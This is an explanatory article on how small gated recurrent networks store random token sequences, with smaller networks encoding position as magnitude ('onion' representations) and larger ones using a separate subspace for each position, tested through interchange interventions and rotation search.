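# Onion representations: how small gated recurrent networks store token sequences by magnitude

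## The repeat task, the network and the idea of a linear representation

An onion representation stores a sequence of symbols in a single vector. Each symbol's identity sets a direction, and its place in the sequence sets the magnitude at which the network writes it. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found this format in small recurrent neural networks trained only to repeat random sequences. These networks output the symbols from largest to smallest magnitude, like layers peeled off an onion. The largest networks in the same experiments instead store each position in a separate part of the vector.

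A recurrent neural network reads its input one token at a time, where a token is a symbol from a fixed list. Between tokens it carries forward a vector of N numbers, called the hidden state, and anything the network retains about what it has read must be stored in those numbers. Researchers have studied such vectors for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, cites an early example from 1991, in which Jeffrey Elman tracked the hidden state of a simple recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

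### The repeat task

The network reads a sequence of random tokens followed by a special end-of-input token, and then has to output the same tokens in the same order. For example, after reading "b d a c" and the end token, it should output "b d a c". Csordás and colleagues drew each token independently from 30 symbols, so a symbol can repeat within a sequence, and they picked the length at random from 1 to 9.

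Because the tokens are random, the network can't use the start of a sequence to predict the rest, as it partly could with English text, so it has to store the whole sequence. There are 30⁹ sequences of length nine, roughly 20 trillion, and the network has to be able to tell all of them apart.

The network also has to repeat the sequence from a single vector. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, can look back at earlier tokens while it writes, but a recurrent network can't. After reading the last token, it has to produce all its output from the final hidden state, which Csordás and colleagues call a "bottle-neck" between input and output. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) had already compressed a sequence into one fixed-length vector in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*. Their design was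 less demanding because one network read the phrase and another wrote the translation, receiving a fresh copy of the summary vector at every step. In the repeat task, a single network with one set of weights does both jobs and gets no such copy. Each time it outputs a token, it changes the same numbers that store the tokens still to come.

A small network has enough raw capacity to store the sequence. Specifying one of 30⁹ sequences takes about 44 bits, and even 48 numbers at 16 bits each hold 768. But the network may lack room to store the sequence in a format that its fairly simple operations can write and read, which is why the choice of format is worth studying.

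### The gated recurrent unit

The networks in these experiments are gated recurrent units, or GRUs, a design that Cho and colleagues introduced in the same 2014 paper as a simpler relative of the long short-term memory network (LSTM). At each step t a GRU computes four things:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) &&\text{(update gate)}\\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r) &&\text{(reset gate)}\\
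u_t &= \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h) &&\text{(candidate)}\\
h_t &= (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t &&\text{(new hidden state)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is a learned vector that stands for the current token, and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state before the network reads that token, with $h_0 = 0$. Training sets the matrices W and U and the vectors b. σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each of the N entries of the hidden state is called a channel.

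The update gate has one number per channel, which sets the mix of the channel's old value and the new candidate value. At 0, the channel keeps its old value and the current token has no effect on it, while at 1 the candidate replaces the old value completely. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares this gate to a mixing valve for hot and cold water, which roughly holds if each of the N channels has its own valve.

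The reset gate acts earlier, while the network is computing the candidate, which is the proposed new content. The candidate depends on the current token and on however much of the old state the reset gate lets through. Where the gate is close to 0, the old state drops out of the computation and the unit behaves as though the current token were the first in the sequence, as Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) describe in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*.

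Csordás and colleagues print $h_t$ inside the gates and the candidate, where the equations above have $h_{t-1}$. This must be a slip, since $h_t$ is not computed until the last line; Chung and colleagues use $h_{t-1}$. Cho and colleagues define the update gate the other way round, so that a value near 1 keeps the old state. Below, an open gate (near 1) lets new content in and a closed gate (near 0) keeps it out.

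Substituting the last equation into itself, step after step, shows what the update gate does to a whole sequence:

$$
h_L = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \Big[\, z_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{L} (1 - z_k) \Big] \odot u_j
$$

The final state is a sum with one term per token, and the gates alone set the weight of each term. If a channel's gate stays at 0.5 for three tokens, the newest candidate has weight 0.5, the one before it 0.25, and the oldest 0.125. If the gate is instead fully open for the first token and shut from then on, the channel holds only the first candidate, at full strength. Each candidate can also depend on the earlier state, so in a trained network the terms may not separate the tokens as cleanly as the sum suggests. Much of the argument about how these networks store order depends on how the gates change over the sequence.

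To produce output, the network multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Each symbol's score is therefore a weighted sum of the N channels plus a bias, and the network outputs the symbol with the highest score. During the output phase, the network also receives each token it produces as its next input (output feedback, or autoregressive decoding), so at every step it has information about which token it just produced.

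Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs over the more common LSTMs because a GRU carries only one vector from step to step, and one vector is easier to alter in a controlled way than two. An LSTM carries both a memory cell and an output that exposes part of it. The researchers were also thinking of structured state-space models, a newer family of recurrent designs meant as alternatives to the transformer that need less computation.

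### Training and accuracy

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs on one million random sequences. They used hidden states of 48, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1024 numbers, with five runs for each size. Each run lasted up to 40,000 steps of 256 sequences, or about ten passes over the data. They calculated the training loss only from the output phase and ignored anything the network emitted while still reading.

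The test set consists of another 5,000 generated sequences, none of which occur in the training set. Only 27,930 different sequences of three tokens or fewer exist. If all nine lengths are equally common, the training set holds over 300,000 sequences that short, including nearly all the possible ones. Almost all the test sequences must then have four tokens or more, which makes the test harder.

| Hidden state size N | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
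|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy (mean of five runs) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Exact match counts a sequence as correct only if every token in it is right. A network that got each token right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would repeat only 63% of nine-token sequences perfectly. To reach 0.95 on such sequences, it would need to get about 99.4% of tokens right. So even the smallest network has solved the task for practical purposes. Csordás and colleagues reach the same conclusion, though they say that only the smallest model falls short of a perfect score, when the model of size 64 also does, at 0.97.

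These figures are a rough ceiling on accuracy for every later experiment that alters a hidden state and has the network decode it. At size 48, the network gets around one sequence in twenty wrong even without any alteration.

### Directions and subspaces

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, (x, y), and must hold two quantities, a and b. The obvious format puts a in x and b in y. Raising a by one then moves the state by (1, 0), so (1, 0) is the direction of a. Similarly, the direction of b is (0, 1).

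A trained network need not store a and b in separate numbers. It might write a along (1, 1) and b along (1, −1), which makes the state (a + b, a − b). Neither number alone is enough to determine a, but half their sum gives a and half their difference gives b. Adding 2 to both numbers raises a by 2 and leaves b unchanged. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts a and b back on separate axes.

A subspace is a set of directions that one can read or replace as a block. In the two-number example, the line along (1, 1) is the subspace that holds a. In a state of 1024 numbers, a subspace might have dozens of dimensions, enough to hold any of 30 tokens. If the third token of a sequence has its own subspace, overwriting that subspace changes only the third token.

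In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish two properties that the word "linear" covers here. They use "feature" to mean any quantity that depends on the input, such as whether a text is about cats. Linear representation means that the state is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the state's entries recovers a feature's value.

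Their illustration has two features, "cat" and "happy", whose vectors are not at right angles. If, to use made-up numbers, cat points along (1, 0) and happy along (1, 1), the state is (cat + happy, happy). The second entry gives happy, and the first minus the second gives cat, so both are linearly accessible although their directions overlap. Reading one feature requires weights that cancel the direction of the other. If both features point in the same direction, no weights can cancel one and keep the other, so a weighted sum can only return a mixture of the two.

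Garg and colleagues prove that accessibility requires a larger state than representing features as a sum of vectors does. When at most k of a large number of features are active at once, the state's size must be roughly proportional to k if any decoding method is allowed, and roughly to k² if decoding must be linear (ignoring logarithmic factors in both cases). A state can therefore be a sum of feature vectors and still be too small for weighted sums to recover the features.

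### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks encode concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted five papers that used the phrase up to 2022, and 612 by the end of 2025. Many of them assume the claim without testing it, because popular tools such as linear probes and steering vectors (directions that an experimenter adds to a state to shift the output) depend on it.

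Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak and a strong form of the idea of linear representation in his 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, and most later writers use his distinction. The weak form holds that networks represent "some or many" of their features as directions. The strong form holds that they represent "all (or the vast majority of)" their features that way. Smith thought the evidence for the weak form was considerable and the strong form was much more speculative. In a later review, posted with the LessWrong copy of the essay, he wrote that he should have been more confident that the strong form is wrong. He added that far fewer people now hold it.

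Smith's parenthesis makes some difference, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all features but is much weaker evidence against a claim about the vast majority of them, especially if it comes from a network with 64 channels. Lee and colleagues omit the parenthesis when they restate the strong form, and they list the GRU result among its counterexamples. Whether it is one depends on whether the onion format is non-linear in the relevant sense.

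The linear representation hypothesis once also held that each feature takes up a single dimension. Joshua Engels and colleagues challenged this in 2024 with features that need more than one, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Chris Olah, whose group had popularised the hypothesis, replied that the claim about directions was more significant. Csordás and colleagues follow Olah and count a token as linearly represented even if it fills a subspace of several dimensions, so a circular feature would not be a counterexample for them.

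### Changing a state instead of reading it

An interchange intervention runs a network on two inputs, a base and a source, replaces part of the base run's hidden state with the same part of the source run's, and continues the base run from the altered state. If that part holds only the third token, the output should be the base sequence with its third token replaced by the source's. An output that changes as predicted is evidence that the network uses the information in that part of the state. A probe, which is a separate model trained to read information out of a frozen network's state, can only establish that the information is there.

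The terms "base" and "source" come from the formal literature, for instance *Causal Abstraction* (2023). For the repeat task, Csordás and colleagues build their pairs so that neither input contains the whole target output. For example, if the target is "b d a c" and positions 1 and 3 are under test, the base has random tokens at those two positions, "X d Y c", and the source has random tokens at the other two, "b 4 a 1". With no swap, the network outputs the base. If the swap replaces the whole state, the network outputs the source. It outputs "b d a c" only if the swap transfers positions 1 and 3 from the source and leaves 2 and 4 unchanged.

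In practice, a probe can read information from a network accurately without showing where to intervene to change the network's behavior. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studies how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Its probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, but interventions at a single position transferred the task to another prompt 0% of the time. Transfer did occur when the intervention covered nearly all the positions together, so the models were using the information.

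Sometimes the two kinds of evidence agree. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network trained on Othello games. Probes recover the board position from the network's internal activations, and changing those activations shifts its predictions towards moves that would be legal on the altered board.

To perform a swap, an experimenter has to know which part of the state to exchange. If the directions are tilted relative to the channels, as in the (a + b, a − b) example, no set of individual channels isolates one token. The usual remedy is distributed alignment search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It learns a rotation of the state that puts each variable on its own dimensions, if such a rotation exists.

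## The view that each position has its own subspace

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that such a rotation exists. On this view, some dimensions of the final hidden state store only the first token, others only the second, and so on up to the ninth. Each position therefore has its own subspace, or slot.

Overwriting one slot leaves the other tokens unchanged, and noise in one slot can spoil only one token. Each slot can also be read directly, so the seventh token can be recovered without first working out the six before it. The same state would therefore also serve a task that required the tokens in another order, or only one of them. Csordás and colleagues consider an onion state suited to output in forward or reverse order, but not to arbitrary access.

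Giving each position its own subspace can take many dimensions. The simplest design gives each of the 30 symbols its own channel in each of the nine slots, which takes 270 channels. A network of 1024 units has nearly four times that many, but a network of 64 units has only about seven dimensions per slot if they are split evenly, and one of 48 units has about five. Thirty vectors can still fit into five dimensions if they aren't all at right angles, but the margins for telling the symbols apart are much smaller.

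### Slots in other recurrent networks

The guess was a reasonable one, because earlier work had described several recurrent networks in similar terms. The closest case is a copying task much like the repeat task. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, trained one GRU to read a sequence of one to six digits and another to write it out again, with a state of 60 numbers between them. They then tried to rebuild that state as a sum with one term per digit:

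$$
\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i
$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for the digit (the filler) and $r_i$ a vector for its place in the sequence (the role). The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. A learned linear map then turns the sum into a vector of 60 numbers.

To check the description, McCoy and colleagues replaced the network that reads the digits with the fitted sum and had the original writing network decode it without further training. They tried several definitions of a role and repeated the experiment with networks trained to write the digits in reverse.

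| What a digit's role records | Accuracy, copying | Accuracy, reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Position from the right | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Both positions | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The digits before and after it | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Nothing (order ignored) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Counting positions in the order in which the network has to write the digits gives the better description of how it stores them. That order runs from the left for copying and from the right for reversing.

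This is good evidence that the state is a sum of terms that each join a digit to a position, but weaker evidence that each position has its own subspace. If two positions had role vectors pointing in the same direction, their digits would land in the same subspace, and the sum could still fit well. The network's task was also easier than the repeat task was for the small GRUs, because its 60 channels were exactly enough to give each of the ten digits a separate channel at each of the six positions.

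Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, made a more specific claim about slots. They studied plain recurrent networks, which have no gates, on a task that requires a network to output a stream of inputs over and over. In their account, the state contains eight slots. At every step, the content of each slot moves to the one before it, and the content of the first moves to the eighth, from which the network reads its output. Any network with slots has to produce a different item at each step using the same output matrix, and moving the contents makes this possible.

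Karuvally and colleagues compared trained weights with the weights that this circuit predicts. Networks of 128 units matched the prediction closely and solved the task perfectly, as long as training didn't penalize large weights. The smallest networks, with 64 units, didn't match, though they still reached 97% accuracy. The circuit needs exactly 64 dimensions for this task, which left these networks no room to spare, and Karuvally and colleagues think they stored the items in overlapping directions instead of separate slots.

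Slots may also help a network generalise. *Brain-like Slot Representation for Sequence Working Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Fusi and Stachenfeld, 2025) builds on recordings of the prefrontal cortex in which each item of a remembered sequence occupies its own low-dimensional subspace. *A tale of two algorithms* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2025) also explains the prefrontal cortex's memory for sequences by slots. When Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks to recall items in order, some networks developed fixed slots and could handle new sequence lengths. Others kept items in subspaces that changed over time, and put items in the wrong order at new lengths. Standard training produced both kinds, so a network that solves such a task need not have fixed slots.

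Two other studies found that memories can move after they are stored. In *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021), networks had to report the orientations of two lines shown one after the other. While a network encoded the second line, it shifted the memory of the first into a different subspace, which kept it separate from the new input.

Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024), in *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs to compare each picture in a series with one from up to three steps earlier. Classifiers fitted to recognise an object from the network's state when the object appeared did poorly at later steps, which counts against a fixed slot for each object. An object's subspace depended on how long ago the network had seen it, and a rotation mapped its representation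 from one subspace to the next. Lei and colleagues add that these subspaces may overlap.

The slot view of the repeat task is compatible with slots that move later, because the view applies only to the moment just after the network has read the last token. Overlapping slots are a more serious problem, because overwriting one also disturbs the other.

### How the large network builds its slots

A GRU can use its update gate to build slots. Csordás and colleagues plotted the gate of every channel in a 1024-unit network while it read a sequence. The gates started open, then closed sharply in groups, each group at a different position. Once its gate closed, a channel kept its content. The pattern was the same for all inputs.

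The weights from the sum for $h_L$ explain why this produces slots. Take three groups of channels, a sequence of three tokens, and gates that are either fully open or fully closed:

| | Gate at token 1 | Gate at token 2 | Gate at token 3 | Content at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 0 | 0 | token 1 |
| Group B | 1 | 1 | 0 | token 2 |
| Group C | 1 | 1 | 1 | token 3 |

In group B, the first token enters at full strength, the second replaces it completely, and the third isn't stored. So each group stores the last token that arrived before its gates closed. Real gates never reach exactly 0 or 1, so some trace of other tokens will remain.

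The gates have to close at the right positions. They depend only on the current token and the old state, and since the pattern is the same whatever the tokens are, the timing can't come from the tokens' identities. The state must therefore also carry some kind of count. If a sequence ends after four tokens, the groups that would have closed at later positions are still open, and with idealised gates they all hold the fourth token too. The network then has to ignore these extra copies when it produces its output.

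Each gate acts on a single channel, so the slots in this network line up with individual channels. Listing the channels that close at a given position would identify its slot if the gates alone determined where tokens were stored. But the candidates can carry traces of earlier tokens, so what enters group C at the third step may include information about the second token. The plot gives a clear prediction about where each token is stored, but it doesn't establish that the output depends on those channels in the way the slot view requires.

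### Swapping slots between two sequences

For that, Csordás and colleagues used interchange interventions. They select each position for the swap with a probability of one half. In the example from before, with the target "b d a c", the selected positions are 1 and 3:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | X | d | Y | c |
| Source | b | 4 | a | 1 |
| Slot to keep | source | base | source | base |
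| Expected output | b | d | a | c |

The trained GRU processes the base and the source separately, producing final states $h^b$ and $h^s$. The experimenters then need to move the first and third slots from $h^s$ into $h^b$. They don't know where the slots are, so they learn a rotation R and an assignment A that locate them.

The first step, rotation, multiplies both states by R. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* gives a small example that shows why swapping raw channels isn't enough. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input pair by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the two resulting numbers add up to more than 1.8. The input (1, 1) becomes roughly (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The input (0, 1)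 becomes roughly (−0.34, 0.94), and the network outputs "false".

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first input should give the state for (1, 1) and the answer "true". But swapping the first hidden number gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the network answers "false". The swap works if both states are first rotated back by 20 degrees, because the hidden numbers then equal the inputs. The network therefore keeps its two inputs separate, but on axes that don't match the channels.

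After the rotation, the method has to assign each dimension to a position. In earlier versions of distributed alignment search, experimenters set the size of each subspace by hand and had to try different sizes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this trial and error with a mask learned together with the rotation. Csordás and colleagues also learn the sizes, because they had no reason to expect the subspaces to be equal in size. Every sequence has a first token, but only about one in nine has a ninth, so a network might do better with more dimensions for the first token.

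The assignment of rotated dimensions to positions is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each of the N dimensions, a column for each position, and a spare column. Each row contains a single 1, so a dimension belongs to one position or, if the 1 is in the spare column, to none. This restriction matters because, under the slot view, no dimension serves two positions.

The network can use the spare column to store other information, such as the sequence length. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in general terms, with one subspace for each variable and an extra one for activity that has no effect on behavior. In the repeat task, however, the spare dimensions may well affect the output, since they only have to be independent of which token is at which position.

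Learning a table of zeros and ones is awkward, because gradient descent works by small adjustments and there is nothing between 0 and 1 to adjust. The method gets round this with a hard Gumbel-softmax. Behind each row r of the table lies a row of ordinary numbers $\hat A[r, k]$, one score for each column k. The method adds random noise to every score and puts the 1 in the column with the highest total:

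$$
k^{*} = \arg\max_k \big(\hat A[r,k] + g_k\big), \qquad g_k = -\log(-\log u_k)
$$

Here each $u_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, the probability of choosing a column equals the softmax of the scores. While the scores are close, a dimension moves between positions from one training step to the next, so the search tries many assignments. As one score rises above the others, the choice becomes stable. The method uses the hard choice to make the swap, but it uses the gradient of a smooth softmax to adjust the scores, a technique called a straight-through estimator.

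**Swap and return.** Let m be a vector with a 1 for each dimension that the table assigns to a selected position, and a 0 elsewhere. In the example, m marks the dimensions that belong to positions 1 and 3. The whole intervention is then:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\bar h^{b} &= R\,h^{b}, \qquad \bar h^{s} = R\,h^{s} &&\text{(rotate both states)}\\
\bar h' &= m \odot \bar h^{s} + (1-m)\odot \bar h^{b} &&\text{(swap the marked dimensions)}\\
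h' &= R^{\top}\,\bar h' &&\text{(rotate back)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The transpose $R^{\top}$ undoes the rotation, returning the altered state h′ to the network's channels. If R and A locate the slots correctly, h′ contains b and a from the source, and d and c from the base.

**Training.** The original GRU decodes h′ as it would any other state. The method compares the output with the target "b d a c" and passes the error back through the GRU to R and to the scores behind A. The GRU's own weights must stay frozen, because training them could create slots that weren't there before. The same R and A have to work for every pair of sequences, so they can't treat any one pair specially. Csordás and colleagues trained R and A on the sequences they had used for the GRU and tested them on the held-out set.

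A swap can fail in two ways. If it leaves part of the third token behind, the output may contain Y instead of a. If it brings along part of the source's second token, the output may contain 4 instead of d. A correct output means the swap avoided both errors at every position.

### Single-token swaps at the two ends of the size range

| | N = 48 | N = 64 | N = 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without any swap | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
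| Accuracy after single-token swaps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At 1024 units, the swap works nearly every time in all five runs. A nine-token sequence has 512 possible selections of positions, and the test draws from them at random, so the slots must be exchangeable in almost any combination. This is much stronger evidence for the slot view than successful swaps of one position at a time. The gate pattern also indicates how the network could have built such slots. Together, these results make a strong case that the slot view is right for this network.

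At 48 and 64 units the swap fails completely, with an exact-match score that rounds to 0.00. A method that got each token right half the time, with independent errors, would still produce about 2% of sequences correctly if their lengths ranged evenly from four to nine, so the score would have shown a partial success of that size. The failure is what one would expect if all positions shared the same directions and differed only in magnitude, because then no set of dimensions would belong to one position alone.

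Csordás and colleagues take the results to mean that networks store each token in its own subspace when the state has "enough space". The scores at intermediate sizes fit that reading, since single-token swaps become reliable only at 512 units. The smaller networks must store the sequence in some other way. Before rejecting subspaces altogether, they considered what else a subspace might hold.

### Slots for pairs of tokens

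The paper's second hypothesis is that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens, called bigrams, each in its own subspace. For "b d a c", it would store (b, d), (d, a) and (a, c). A sequence of L tokens has L − 1 such pairs.

Pairs suit a network that receives its own output as input. If the network has just produced d, it receives d as its next input, finds the stored pair that begins with d, and outputs the second token of that pair, a. It then receives a, which leads to c in the same way. The token just produced identifies the next pair, whereas a network with single-token slots needs another way to determine which slot comes next.

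Pairs are convenient to read but redundant, because every token except the first and the last appears in two pairs and so is stored twice. Nine tokens take about 44 bits, while eight pairs with 900 possible values each have room for about 78. Pairs therefore don't compress the sequence, though a small network might still gain from them if they made the output phase simpler.

Repeated tokens are a bigger problem. In "b d b c", the pairs are (b, d), (d, b) and (b, c). Two pairs begin with b, so when b is the input, the pairs alone don't determine whether d or c should follow. With 30 symbols, about 19% of four-token sequences and about 74% of nine-token sequences contain a repeat. If lengths from four to nine are equally frequent, nearly half of all sequences contain one. Even the smallest GRU gets 95% of its test sequences right, so matching pairs by their first token can't be the whole method.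 Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks must have an additional mechanism. A count of the tokens produced so far would be enough, because each pair has its own subspace and the network could use the count to select the right one.

The pair hypothesis resembles the role scheme in which McCoy and colleagues identified each digit by its neighbours. That scheme reached an accuracy of only 0.28 for copying. The comparison is imperfect because their scheme did not include positions, while each pair in the repeat task has a subspace tied to its place in the sequence.

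Testing for pairs requires a different kind of swap. A token in the middle of a sequence belongs to two pairs, one with each neighbour, so changing the token means replacing both pairs. Suppose the target is again "b d a c" and the third token is being tested. The base might be "b d Y c", with the pairs (b, d), (d, Y) and (Y, c). The swap must replace the last two with (d, a) and (a, c) from the source. These pairs also contain d and c, so the source must have the same neighbours around its third token as the base. The source "4 d a c" would work. Its first token can be random, because the swap leaves out the pair (4, d).

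This is also why Csordás and colleagues changed only one token at a time in the pair test. If they selected positions 1 and 3 as before, the source would have to match the target at those positions and at their neighbours, 2 and 4, so it would be the target itself, "b d a c". The swap would replace all three pairs, and the network would output the correct sequence even if it had no pair slots, because the swap would in effect replace its stored sequence with the answer.

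Pair swaps are therefore an easier test than single-token swaps. Csordás and colleagues argue that any network that passes the single-token test must also pass the pair test, since a pair swap moves the tested token along with neighbours that are already the same in both inputs. The 1024-unit network scores 1.00 on pair swaps, but because it has single-token slots, this score is not evidence that it stores pairs. The pair test is informative when single-token swaps fail, and networks of some intermediate sizes pass it despite failing the single-token test.

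Pair swaps score 0.01 in the small networks, with 48 and 64 units, although these networks repeat nearly every sequence correctly when nothing is swapped.

The small networks may have a separate subspace for each position that the method is too weak to find. A rotation in 1024 dimensions has over 500,000 adjustable angles, compared with 2,016 in 64 dimensions and 1,128 in 48. A rotation also preserves angles, so it can't separate two subspaces that aren't at right angles to each other, and such subspaces are more likely when there are fewer dimensions. As evidence that the method is strong enough, Csordás and colleagues point to a control in which it scores 0.95 on pair swaps in 64-unit networks trained without output feedback, though the control reaches only 0.18 at 48 units.

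## The view that position is stored as magnitude

Csordás and colleagues reached their third hypothesis by looking at the update gates of a 64-unit network. All the gates close gradually and together as the sequence goes on, whereas those in the 1024-unit network close sharply in groups. Because the gates in the smaller network move together, they can't send different tokens to different channels, but they can let in each new token more weakly than the last, so that a token's magnitude in the state depends on its position.

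### From gates to magnitudes

The final hidden state is a sum with one term per token, weighted by the gates. If every channel has the same gate values, the weight of token j is a single number:

$$
w_j = z_j \prod_{k=j+1}^{L} (1 - z_k)
$$

The token enters with weight $z_j$, and each later token k shrinks it by a factor of $1 - z_k$. Take three tokens and gates of 1, 0.286 and 0.103:

| Token | Gate when it enters | Shrinkage by later tokens | Final weight |
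|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.714 × 0.897 | 0.641 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.897 | 0.256 |
| 3 | 0.103 | none | 0.103 |

Each weight is 0.4 times the one before. A later gate shrinks all earlier tokens by the same factor, so the ratios between them no longer change once they are in the state. To keep the ratio at a constant γ, the gates have to follow

$$
z_{j+1} = \frac{\gamma z_j}{1 + \gamma z_j}
$$

Starting from 1 with γ = 0.4, this gives 0.286, 0.103 and 0.039, and about 0.0004 by the ninth token.

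For the repeat task the oldest token should be the largest, so the gates also have to close fast enough. With a gate of 0.5 for the first token and 0.4 for the second, the first ends up with weight 0.3 and the second with 0.4, because the second gate erases two-fifths of the first token's weight. If the gate stays at 0.6, three tokens end up with weights of 0.096, 0.24 and 0.6, which would suit a network that had to output the sequence in reverse. Csordás and colleagues interpret the gate pattern of the 64-unit network as providing the exponential decay that the repeat task requires.

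This calculation simplifies the GRU by ignoring the traces of earlier tokens that its candidates can carry. The minimal GRU in *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) computes both the gate and the candidate from the current token alone, so every term in its sum belongs to exactly one token. But a single layer of that network couldn't store random tokens by magnitude in this way, because a gate that responds only to the current token can't close as position increases.

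*Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (2018) expands the LSTM's update equation to show that the same kind of sum describes its memory cell. An LSTM has separate gates for admitting new content and deleting old content, whereas a GRU uses a single gate for both. An LSTM could therefore write three tokens at magnitudes 1, 0.4 and 0.16 without shrinking the earlier ones.

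### Reading by peeling

Once the network has read the whole sequence, the first token has the largest magnitude, so the output layer gives its symbol the highest score. Through output feedback, the network receives that token as its next input. It then subtracts the token's vector, scaled to the first position's magnitude, which leaves the second token with the largest magnitude. The network repeats this process until it has output every token.

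This network brings up the next token by removing the one it has just produced, whereas the slot circuit of Karuvally and colleagues moves its contents. Csordás and colleagues therefore say the hypothesis "relies heavily" on output feedback, because without it the network would have no direct signal about which vector to subtract.

A token has to add to the state during the input phase and subtract from it during the output phase. The end token marks the change, but the network has to store the current phase from then on, along with the current scale. In a GRU, the subtraction has to come through the candidate, whose entries can be negative.

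### A hand-built example

To show the mechanism in isolation, Csordás and colleagues built a toy model with a vector memory h and a separate number s for the current scale:

$$
h_{t+1} = h_t + s_t\, x_t
$$

The scale starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.4 at each input step. When output begins, it jumps to −1 and shrinks by the same factor. Training sets only the token vectors and the output layer. All five trained copies of the model reached perfect accuracy on the validation set, so a model using this format can solve the task. A trained GRU has to keep the scale and the memory in one vector and learn the schedule, which is fixed in the toy model.

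The printed equations appear to leave out the end token. If that token took up the step with scale −1, the network would subtract the first real token at a scale of only 0.4 and leave 0.6 of it behind. The example below skips the end token, so the network subtracts each token at the same scale it used to add it.

The example sequence is "b d b c", and the token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The four tokens enter at scales of 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. The table gives the amount of each symbol in the memory at each output step.

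| Output step | b | d | c | Output | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.4 | 0.064 | b | 1 from b |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.064 | d | 0.4 from d |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.064 | b | 0.16 from b |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.064 | c | 0.064 from c |

The two copies of b lie along the same direction, so their magnitudes add up to 1.16. Subtracting 1 removes the first copy and leaves the second at its original magnitude, 0.16. Peeling therefore needs no extra mechanism for repeated tokens, whereas matching pairs by their first token does.

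Psychologists have used a similar idea to explain how people recall lists. In competitive queuing models, the items of a list are active to different degrees, and the most active one is recalled first and then suppressed. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* traces this type of model to Stephen Grossberg. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, call the onion format a primacy gradient, this literature's term for activity that is strongest for the earliest item.

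The two mechanisms treat repeated items differently. The recall model in *Can activated long-term memory maintain serial order information?* sets an item's activation to −999 after selecting it, to prevent a second recall. Applied to "b d b c", that rule would remove both copies of b after the first output, whereas subtraction at the right scale removes only one.

### How fast the magnitudes have to fall

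Csordás and colleagues chose a decay of 0.4 because any value below 0.5 lets the current token outweigh everything after it. The proof is short if the token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Each symbol's score can then be the total magnitude stored along its own direction. Suppose the next token to output has magnitude 1. The worst case is that all the later tokens are copies of a single rival symbol, whose magnitudes add up to

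$$
\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots < \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}
$$

The right-hand side is below 1 whenever γ is below 0.5. When γ is 0.4, the rival's total cannot exceed 0.667. Each correct subtraction leaves the remaining magnitudes in the same ratios as before, so the argument applies again at the next step and holds for sequences of any length, as long as the arithmetic is exact.

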